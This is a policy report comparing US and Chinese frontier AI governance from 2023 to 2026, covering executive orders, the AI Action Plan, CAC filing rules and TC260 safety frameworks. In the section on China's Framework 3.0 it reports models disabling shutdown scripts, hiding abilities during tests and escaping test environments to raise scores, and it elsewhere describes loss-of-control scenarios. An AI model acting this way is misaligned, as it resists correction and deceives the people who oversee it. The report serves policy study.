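# US and Chinese frontier AI policy, 2023 to 2026: are the two governments converging on acceleration?

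## Who makes AI policy in Washington and Beijing, and what counts as convergence?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building them. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and analyse, and is not built for just one of those tasks. GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in March 2023, was a frontier model then but no longer is. American and Chinese companies lead the field, and since 2023 both governments have made policy for it, sometimes to speed up development and sometimes to restrain it.

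Official interest rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published draft rules for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) on 11 April 2023 and final rules in July, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of official Chinese documents. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October. Days later Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology.

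From 2017 to early 2020, Chinese officials combined state planning and heavy investment with very little regulation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They then regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic media in 2022, with control of information as a central goal of both measures (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). China therefore already had binding rules when ChatGPT appeared. According to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the gap with the United States alarmed China's leaders, who had just spent two years cracking down on their own technology companies, and they began to rethink how much to control those companies and how much to encourage them.

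The United States had no comparable federal rules for AI services. Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* recounts that Biden administration officials considered frontier models' capabilities strategically critical, and that they based their chip export controls partly on the idea that AI might soon start improving itself rapidly.

### The American institutions

Congress passes statutes, which bind companies and citizens and stay in force until Congress changes them or a court strikes them down. One such statute, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill. The act consists of directions to federal agencies, according to House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026). By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general statute on what frontier developers must do.

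Presidents have filled much of that space with executive orders. An executive order is a written directive, usually to federal officials, and it has the force of law only if it draws on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. Its most important weakness here is that a later president can generally revoke it, as Richards (2021) notes in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report. *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, from the same service, describes a policy that was reversed repeatedly. The first President Bush ordered federal contractors to tell employees that they need not join a union. Clinton reversed the order in 1993, the second Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Biden's AI order lasted about fifteen months before Donald Trump revoked it.

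Within the executive branch, the Commerce Department does much of the detailed work on AI policy. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, which tests models for national security risks. Another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), administers export controls, which require a licence to supply advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Companies that violate these controls face penalties.

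On 4 October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force that is to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026). The name "Super Intelligence Force" comes from an order Trump had signed five days earlier to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", which the White House describes in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that "Super Intelligence", or SI, is now the preferred term for the technology in federal documents.

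On the day of that order, Trump also announced a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with such companies instead of regulating them. A voluntary commitment of this sort is the weakest American instrument, since a company that misses a deadline breaks no law, but it can be quite specific. According to a White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place a month later. They made a softer commitment on independent oversight, saying they "will aim" to have an independent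 board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

The fifty states also pass their own statutes, which give way only where federal law displaces them (called preemption). In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. The order did not itself void any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) counts three main federal attempts to override the states in the year that followed (the order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement) and notes that none was a statute. Coverage of American AI policy often makes a presidential announcement look like a change in the law.

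### The Chinese institutions

In China the Communist Party stands above the state. Article 3 of the Legislation Law places all lawmaking under Party leadership (China Daily's English version, *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2023). In practice, according to Sheehan, real power runs through direct reporting lines to Party bodies or through Party committees inside state organisations. The State Council, the national cabinet, sits below the Party leadership and issues the major development plans. Nearly all AI regulation comes from the tier below the State Council.

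The CAC is the most important regulator in that tier. It has led the writing and enforcement of China's binding AI rules, and it also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff. After ChatGPT's release, the leadership apparently also asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. No official document announced this, and Sheehan says it is unclear from outside how the coordination works or how effective it is. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI, co-signs the CAC's regulations and supplies much of the technical work behind them. The science ministry, which probably led the drafting of the 2017 national AI plan, now mostly advises the leadership and funds large projects.

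Chinese legal documents are ranked by authority. Below the constitution are laws, which only the National People's Congress and its standing committee can pass. Next come the State Council's administrative regulations, and then departmental rules, which ministries and bodies such as the CAC issue, often under the title "measures". Departmental rules bind companies, but under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a department may not add to anyone's obligations without grounds in a law or in a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Where a matter falls to several departments, Article 92 calls for either a State Council regulation or a joint rule, which helps explain why some rules have long lists of signatories. Morrison Foerster notes, for example, that four bodies issued the rules on identifying AI-generated content that took effect in September 2025.

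China has no comprehensive AI law. Legal scholars have drafted several, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* notes that the drafts have no legal effect. It describes a set of rules that the CAC and other departments have added to general laws, one technology at a time. Earlier plans included a standalone act, but according to Chambers and Partners, recent legislative work has focused on fitting AI into existing law.

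The authority of State Council opinions is harder for an outsider to judge. The name suggests advice, and opinions belong to a broad class of "normative documents" that Yang (2017) describes as lacking formal recognition as a source of law. Yet the State Council addressed its 2025 opinions on AI Plus, the national initiative to spread AI through the economy and government, to every provincial government and every ministry, according to the translation in CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). OODA Loop calls such documents directive roadmaps and says that ministries, enterprises and research institutes must all expect to comply. That seems right for officials but is probably too strong for private companies, which feel the pressure indirectly, through how funding is allocated and what local officials need to show their superiors.

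Plans also carry more weight in China than the English word implies. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026 and runs to 2030, binds government bodies throughout the country. Under a new law on development planning, ministries and local governments must draw up their own arrangements to match the plan, and central funds go first to its major projects, as Jernite, Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*, a draft report. By contrast, the US AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", is a statement of intent that takes effect only as far as agencies, budgets and later orders carry it out.

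Technical standards rank lowest in legal force, at least formally. The standards committee TC260, which works under the CAC, publishes practice guides that Morrison Foerster classes as guidance rather than binding regulation. But the CAC requires developers to register generative AI models and test them before release. Technical standards specify what those tests involve, so developers that need to pass have little reason to treat the standards as optional.

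Chinese provinces have more power to legislate than Jernite and colleagues suggest. They write that local governments adapt or implement national rules rather than propose new ones, so disputes over preemption are rarer than in the United States. But Article 82 of the Legislation Law allows provinces to legislate first on most matters that national law does not yet cover. If a national law or regulation later contradicts the local one, the conflicting provisions become void and the province must revise or repeal them. By contrast, an American state can take such a dispute to court and may win.

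### Acceleration, caution and convergence

Acceleration is policy meant to speed up the development of AI or its use across the economy. A government can pursue one without the other. Frontier acceleration helps developers build more capable models, for example by easing permits for data centres and their power supply. Just Security notes that Trump pursued easier permits more aggressively than Biden had. Adoption acceleration spreads the use of existing AI. According to SESEC, the State Council's AI Plus opinions set a target of over 70% adoption of new AI applications, such as agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

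Both kinds appear in US and Chinese policy. The AI Action Plan also includes programmes to help particular industries adopt AI faster. Jamestown Foundation (2025) interprets the Chinese leadership as treating frontier breakthroughs and the spread of AI through the economy as mutually reinforcing, and traces local Chinese initiatives on artificial general intelligence (AGI) back to 2020. AGI usually means a system that could match or exceed people at most mental work.

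Caution here means policy that makes development or release wait on tests, duties, permission or agreed limits, whatever the motive. China's tests therefore count, even though the CAC designed them mainly to keep politically unwelcome content off the internet and only in about the last two years began to target other dangers, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. Whether the delay makes anyone safer from an accident is a separate question. It is harder to answer from translated documents because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, as the translator's note in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* explains.

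Convergence is a shrinking difference between two governments' policies over time, whatever direction they move in. Suppose that one could score, from 0 to 10, how much each government makes developers wait:

- Country A goes from 8 in 2023 to 5 in 2026.
- Country B goes from 2 in 2023 to 4 in 2026.

A has loosened its policy and B has tightened, narrowing the gap between them from six points to one. They have converged, but hardly on acceleration, since their average strictness has only fallen from 5 to 4.5. If each had instead dropped two points, A from 8 to 6 and B from 2 to 0, both would have accelerated and the gap would still be six. Saying that two governments are converging on acceleration therefore makes two claims, that their policies are getting closer and that both are moving toward acceleration, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of both.

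Formal measures of convergence apply the same subtraction to many policies at once, but someone has to score the policies first, and differences between legal instruments make that difficult. An American company's promise to hire an auditor and a Chinese rule that requires a test before release might look equally cautious on a list of topics, but only the Chinese rule gives a regulator the power to hold up the product.

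A 2025 Just Security article argues that both governments now put growth first and safety second. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that they have different goals, with the United States focused on AGI and China on efficiency, wide adoption and AI in physical products. Both could be true, since two governments can rank growth above safety and still want different kinds of growth.

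## How did US policy change between 2023 and 2025?

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Most of its 36 pages assigned tasks to federal agencies, usually with deadlines, on subjects from bioweapons to visas. Only a small part imposed duties on the companies that build frontier models.

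### The 2023 order

The compulsory part relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Section 4.2 gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order defined such a model partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and partly by dangerous abilities. Examples of these abilities were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

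Before training a model, developers cannot be sure what it will be able to do, so the order used computing power as the test until the Commerce Department settled on better criteria. Companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and any cluster of connected machines in one data centre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training, so reaching the cluster threshold would take about 100,000 of them.

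Dividing 10²⁶ by 10²⁰ gives a million seconds. A cluster at the reporting threshold would thus need about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed to train a model at the reporting threshold. Chips never sustain full speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about 29 days. A common rule of thumb also translates the figure into a model's size and training data. It puts training at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

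6 × 10¹² parameters × 1.67 × 10¹³ tokens ≈ 10²⁶ operations

A model with a trillion parameters would therefore have crossed the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, and the same cluster could in theory have reached it in under 17 minutes.

Above the threshold, a company had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to share results from red-teaming (structured attempts to make a model misbehave or reveal flaws). Until NIST published red-teaming guidance, this duty covered any red-teaming the company had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

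These duties were lighter than the order's reputation suggests. Companies had to give the government the results of any tests they ran, but section 4.2 did not expressly require them to run tests, and the order gave no official the power to delay a release. In this report's terms, the duties were therefore a weak form of caution.

Other sections of the order could have led to stricter rules. Officials were to take steps toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security had to recommend how to oversee models that might help people make weapons. The Commerce Department had to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The order required only a public consultation and a report on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

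Much of the order promoted AI. Biden told the State Department and Homeland Security to speed up visas for AI researchers and to modernise immigration routes for experts and startup founders. He asked for at least four new national AI research institutes on top of the existing 25, a programme to train 500 researchers by 2025, and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to shared computing power, data and models. He told the Department of Energy to build AI models to streamline permitting and environmental reviews. The order also discouraged agencies from imposing general bans on their employees' use of generative AI.

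### Biden's last measures and the revocation

Biden's order also called for a national security memorandum, which he issued in October 2024. The memorandum, too, combined promotion with restraint. Under Section 4.8 of the order, it was to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting more AI, set risk-management practices for uses that might affect people's rights or safety, and direct a response to adversaries' use of the technology.

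On 14 January 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure. It was part of what Just Security describes as an effort, begun in his administration's final days, to make permits for data centres and power sources easier to get.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cancelled it together with a list of other Biden measures, according to the notes to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. On 23 July he revoked Biden's infrastructure order as well, in an order on data-centre permits that kept the aim of building faster.

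Three days after the January revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave White House officials 180 days to write a plan for doing so. The same officials had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. Agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, while other work could continue.

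The reporting requirement for frontier developers lapsed with the order that created it, and Executive Order 14179 did not replace the requirement. Agencies also no longer had to finish the tasks the earlier order had assigned them.

Revoking Biden's order did not undo all the work done under it. His administration had already completed its study of open-weight models and concluded, as Just Security recounts, that government restrictions would be premature but that several risks needed continued attention. The Trump administration kept and later built on the NAIRR pilot, which was already running, and the council of chief AI officers, a post that Biden's order had required in each agency.

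Some duties also had a separate basis in statute, which Trump could not revoke. The Advancing American AI Act, for example, requires agencies' annual inventories of their AI uses. The status of the 2024 memorandum is less clear. It grew out of Biden's order and so fell within the review, but Executive Order 14179 does not mention it. That order singled out only two memoranda for change, both from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on federal agencies' use and purchase of AI. It gave OMB 60 days to revise them.

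### The AI Action Plan

The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, exactly six months after Executive Order 14179. *White House AI Action Plan* (Edwards, 2026) counts more than 90 federal policy actions in it. The plan groups them under three pillars: accelerating innovation, building American AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

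The innovation pillar of America's AI Action Plan begins with regulation, arguing that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan recommends that OMB work with agencies to find and repeal federal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also calls for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, to check whether they rest on legal theories that unduly burden the industry. Agencies with discretionary AI funds should consider a state's regulatory climate before awarding money there, although the plan also promises not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

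The plan says developers should decide whether to release open-weight models, and the government should create a supportive environment for such models. It also proposes a financial market for compute. Startups and academics often have to sign long contracts for large amounts of computing power, and spot and forward markets, like those for commodities, are meant to let them buy it as they need it. The Commerce Department would also encourage smaller businesses to use open models.

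The infrastructure pillar focuses on permits and electricity. It proposes new exemptions from detailed environmental review for data-centre work that normally has little effect on the environment, and it would open federal land to data centres and the power stations that supply them. It would also stop power plants from closing early, to keep the grid stable. The plan would bar adversaries' technology from this infrastructure and create new security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work.

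The administration wanted to sell other countries "full-stack" packages, in which a group of companies offers chips, models, software and standards together. Public lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help to arrange the deals, which would be open only to countries willing to join an American "AI alliance". The plan also called for stricter enforcement of chip export controls. At home, the administration used procurement to influence the content of models. Federal agencies were to buy only from developers whose language models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

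"Winning the Race" covers security in more detail than its title suggests. Under the plan, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, nuclear and explosives risks. It was also to examine adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system). "Winning the Race" concedes that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposes a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack.

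For biosecurity, the plan requires institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar molecules only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Biden's order had already attached a similar condition to life-science funding, but it accepted a supplier's voluntary statement as evidence, while the plan calls for enforcement instead. The plan would also add AI failures to the government's existing procedures for cyberattacks and require security officers to consult their agency's AI officers when such a failure occurs.

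| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | AI Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Compulsory reports on training, security and test results | No reporting duty; evaluations in partnership with developers |
| Open-weight models | Consultation and a report on risks and benefits | Developers decide; government encourages use |
| Synthetic DNA | Screening as a condition of research funding, with supplier statements as evidence | A similar condition, with enforcement |
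| Data centres and power | AI tools for permitting; a report on AI and the grid | Environmental exemptions, federal land, a larger grid |
| Foreign customers | Reports on large training runs on US clouds | Full-stack exports to allies; tighter controls on rivals |
| Foreign researchers | Faster visas and wider immigration routes | No immigration measures |
| Bias and rights | Protection against discrimination | Diversity and misinformation removed from NIST's risk framework |

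### A reversal or a change of priority?

The strongest evidence of a reversal is the change in legal force. The reporting duty was the main requirement Biden's order placed on frontier developers, and it was gone after January 2025. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to obtain information from AI companies, while the plan mentions it as one possible source of investment in manufacturing. The aims changed too. Biden's order listed safety first among eight principles and included a separate principle on equity and civil rights. Just Security points out that the plan never uses the phrase "AI safety".

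America's AI Action Plan defends the revocation by saying that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The order's sections on critical infrastructure and weapons risks partly support that description, because they directed officials to prepare possible rules. But the order itself did not require developers to get a licence or wait before releasing a model, and the burden Trump removed was small.

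Much of the security work continued under other names. Ten of the plan's 30 policy headings deal mainly with testing, security or misuse, not counting export controls. According to Just Security, safety no longer has the roughly equal standing with growth that it had under Biden, but the testing arrangements could support stricter measures later if dangers materialise. Continuity is clear in biosecurity, where the Trump administration proposed to tighten Biden's policy.

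Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser in Biden's White House, described Trump's approach as "not the absence of AI regulation but its rearrangement" (Hendrix and Lennett 2026, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*). In her view, the government intervenes through trade restrictions, industrial policy, immigration controls and action against state laws. Democrats in Congress have also attacked this intervention. At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren called the administration's purchase of stakes in companies such as Intel "socialism" and said that it undercut the plan's free-market aims (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

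The United States moved toward acceleration between 2023 and 2025, but most of the evidence fits a change of priority better than a reversal. The Trump administration did reverse policy on the reporting duty and civil rights. On open-weight models, it mostly changed the government's attitude, since Biden's officials had already decided against restrictions. On foreign researchers, the 2023 order was the more accelerationist of the two documents. Overall, the United States had fewer binding precautions to drop than the contrast between the two presidents' language implies.

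A list of proposals is also weak evidence that work continued, because agencies may not act on proposals such as those on interpretability or incident response.

### What the plan had led to by late 2026

Procurement is the clearest example of a recommendation becoming a requirement. On the day he published the plan, Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that put the plan's procurement item into effect, as CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* explains. In December 2025, OMB issued detailed guidance for agencies. According to Edwards, the guidance sets contract terms meant to ensure that language models seek the truth and remain ideologically neutral, but advises agencies not to require vendors to disclose their models' parameters. These terms bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

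Executive Order 14320, also issued on the plan's first day, set up a national effort to promote exports of full-stack AI packages, according to the excerpt in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025). With this order and the data-centre permit order that replaced Biden's, three parts of the plan had presidential backing from the first day.

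The administration's page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists four later orders that extended the programme, dated from 30 September 2025 to 2 June 2026. They cover childhood cancer research, the Genesis Mission on AI for science, state AI laws, and the security of advanced models. The order on state laws went well beyond the plan's promise to respect prudent ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state regulation of AI development altogether, according to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). The health, veterans' and state departments had adopted AI strategies by January 2026, as Edwards reports.

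The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), took up the security side of the plan. In late May, the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The final order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

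Officials also had to design a voluntary arrangement that would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would then choose together which partners got early access, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

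The 2026 arrangement has less legal force than Biden's reporting duty, but it could let Trump's officials use a model before its release, whereas Biden's were entitled to documents about it. The trigger is now a model's measured ability in cyberattacks instead of the computing power used to train it. This is a more direct measure of danger, but it leaves out biological weapons and loss of control.

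The lead agency also changed. The plan had put CAISI in charge of evaluating national security risks, but the June order gives the decision on covered models to the National Security Agency and only a consulting role to NIST, CAISI's parent body. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by November 2026 CAISI had "Super Intelligence" in its name and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The September accord with AI companies did not add any legal duties.

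## What does China require of AI developers?

The CAC regulates AI mainly at the point where a company offers it to the public. The central government's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without serving the mainland public. Under these rules, a Chinese laboratory can train a model of any size for its own use without telling the CAC. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, began with training and applied whether or not the company released the model.

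### What a company does before releasing a chatbot

Article 17 of the Interim Measures applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase sounds narrow, but a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject easily fits it. In practice, the company goes through three procedures:

1. It registers its algorithm. This duty comes from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers. The company tells the CAC what the algorithm does and attaches its own assessment of the risks.
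2. It carries out a security assessment, which means testing the training data and the model's answers and writing up the results.
3. It files the model. The provincial branch of the CAC receives the assessment and supporting documents, tries out the model and passes the case to Beijing. The Interim Measures do not describe this as a separate step, and regulators developed it from Article 17.

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, set out the assessment in a technical document in February 2024. The company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and if it samples 300 of these, the model must refuse at least 285. It then samples 300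 questions that the model should answer, of which the model may refuse no more than 15. This last test stops developers from passing the others with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. None of these tests measures whether a model could attack a computer network or resist being shut down.

A company that builds its chatbot on another company's filed model usually only has to register the product with the provincial office. TC260's document requires developers who use another company's foundation model to choose one that has completed filing, which in practice rules out the leading American models. Under Article 20, the CAC can also have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

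These procedures can delay a release. Baidu, the Chinese search company, introduced its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, about two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Part of that delay came from waiting for the rules themselves. By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted 302 filings, 238 of them in that year, so the system has not limited the market to a few favoured companies. However, the CAC lists only successful filings, so its lists do not show how many companies gave up or had to retrain a model first.

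After release, the company is legally responsible for the chatbot's output as a producer of online content. If it finds illegal content, the Interim Measures require it to stop generating and spreading it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also handle complaints, protect users' personal information and take steps against overuse by minors. It must have trained the model on lawfully obtained data and respected intellectual property, and inspectors can ask where the data came from and how workers labelled it.

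China's rules apply less clearly to open-weight models. The Interim Measures define a provider as someone who offers a generative AI service, including through a programming interface, and it is unclear whether publishing a model's parameters for download counts as offering a service. This matters more in China than in the United States. According to Jernite and colleagues, 15 Chinese organisations and four American ones released the weights of their own models with 250 billion parameters or more on Hugging Face between the start of 2025 and mid-2026.

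### How the CAC softened its draft

The April 2023 draft was much stricter than the final July text. It covered research and development of generative AI products, which the final text exempts if there is no service to the public. It also required a security assessment for every public service, while Article 17 of the final text requires one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

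The draft's most impractical requirement was that providers guarantee the accuracy and objectivity of their training data and that generated content be true and accurate. A language model produces likely text, and no developer can guarantee that the text will always be true. The final version requires "effective measures" to improve data quality and the accuracy of answers, which a company can at least show that it has taken.

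The CAC also dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content. It replaced the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan with penalties under existing laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, Article 21 allows regulators to warn the company, criticize it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

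Only the CAC signed the draft, while seven agencies signed the final text, including the economic planning and science ministries. The final text added support for shared computing resources and public training data. Article 4 still requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism. The changes made compliance feasible and exempted research, but gave users little more freedom to discuss politics.

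### Labels and larger fines

The Interim Measures took their labelling duty from the existing rules on synthetic media. More detailed rules took effect in September 2025. They require a visible or audible notice on AI-generated content that people might take for real, and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the service provider. Platforms must check for this label and warn viewers when content is, or appears to be, synthetic. This shifts some of the work from AI developers to social media companies.

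In October 2025 the standing committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law, with effect from 1 January 2026. A new article on AI commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article creates no separate duty for developers, but a government department could use it as the legal basis it needs to impose new duties on them.

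The standing committee's changes to the Cybersecurity Law's penalties will affect companies more directly. They raise the maximum fine for violations with especially serious consequences to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, the higher fines can apply to AI providers without any change to the Measures.

### From content to loss of control

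China has addressed the dangers that most worry frontier AI researchers mostly through guidance. TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, but no version is binding on developers.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists loss of control last among its risks, under ethics. It describes AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. The technical measures it lists for ethical risks would do little against such a system. They are filtering data and checking outputs to prevent discrimination, plus emergency controls for AI in key sectors. Elsewhere TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but it did not give a figure, as Biden's order had done a year earlier.

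The September 2025 version made preventing loss of control a governing principle. It also added a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence to the scenario, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted in China Daily (2025), saw the change as a shift from only preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

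Version 2.0 also proposes more remedies, including human control at critical stages and "circuit breakers" that could stop a system in extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They consider Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, such as criminals retraining them for malicious purposes. Its proposed response to these risks is weak, however, and amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

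Under version 2.0, how much protection an AI application needs depends on how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists five resulting grades, from low to extremely serious risk. Ten days after publishing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for this grading.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to get a better score. It lists such behaviour among the safety risks of models themselves, rather than as a speculative future risk. The preface also warns that AI shows signs of improving itself recursively, at a pace that could escape human control.

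Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drew up version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework with research institutes and companies, under the CAC's guidance. This official backing gives the framework more weight than an academic paper, but Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a non-mandatory benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee products. The framework also uses "safety" broadly. The first and third versions both classify foreign export controls as a safety risk because the controls can cut off China's supply of chips. Both versions also give priority to innovation.

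Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn this guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does with comparable NIST documents. Labelling supports their view, since TC260 called for explicit and implicit labels in September 2024 and binding rules were in force a year later. But labels also help the CAC police content, which it already wanted to do. Circuit breakers have not become a general legal requirement, so frontier safety guidance would probably take longer than labelling to become law.

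### Agents and artificial companions

An AI agent can do damage without producing any prohibited text, for example by deleting a company's files. Chinese authorities had reason to worry about this in spring 2026, when the open-source agent OpenClaw was spreading through Chinese workplaces. A national database recorded 111 vulnerabilities associated with OpenClaw in two weeks of April, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks*.

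On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning ministry and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents, telling developers to improve their ability to detect improper behaviour, intervene, block it and recover from it. According to the Straits Times, the policy names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

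Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* classifies this text as a policy document, which seems a better description than "a set of rules", as press reports often call it. The policy outlines a system in which stricter duties would come later and depend on the sector. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk fields such as healthcare and public safety would have mandatory standards, filing and product recalls, while low-risk fields would regulate themselves.

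The same document promotes agents heavily. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the document supports AI Plus, the national adoption drive, and identifies 19 uses in areas from scientific research to social governance. City News Service also mentions a 70% adoption target for 2027, like the one in AI Plus. Officials who must meet that target have a reason to keep the safety duties manageable.

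Two technical standards could make the policy more concrete. In June 2026 China introduced its first national standard for connecting agents. It includes a unified identity system, which Cao (2026) compares to digital ID cards in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The standard's aims include lower costs and wider business use as well as security. In July the national standards authority approved the drafting of a mandatory standard, "Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications".

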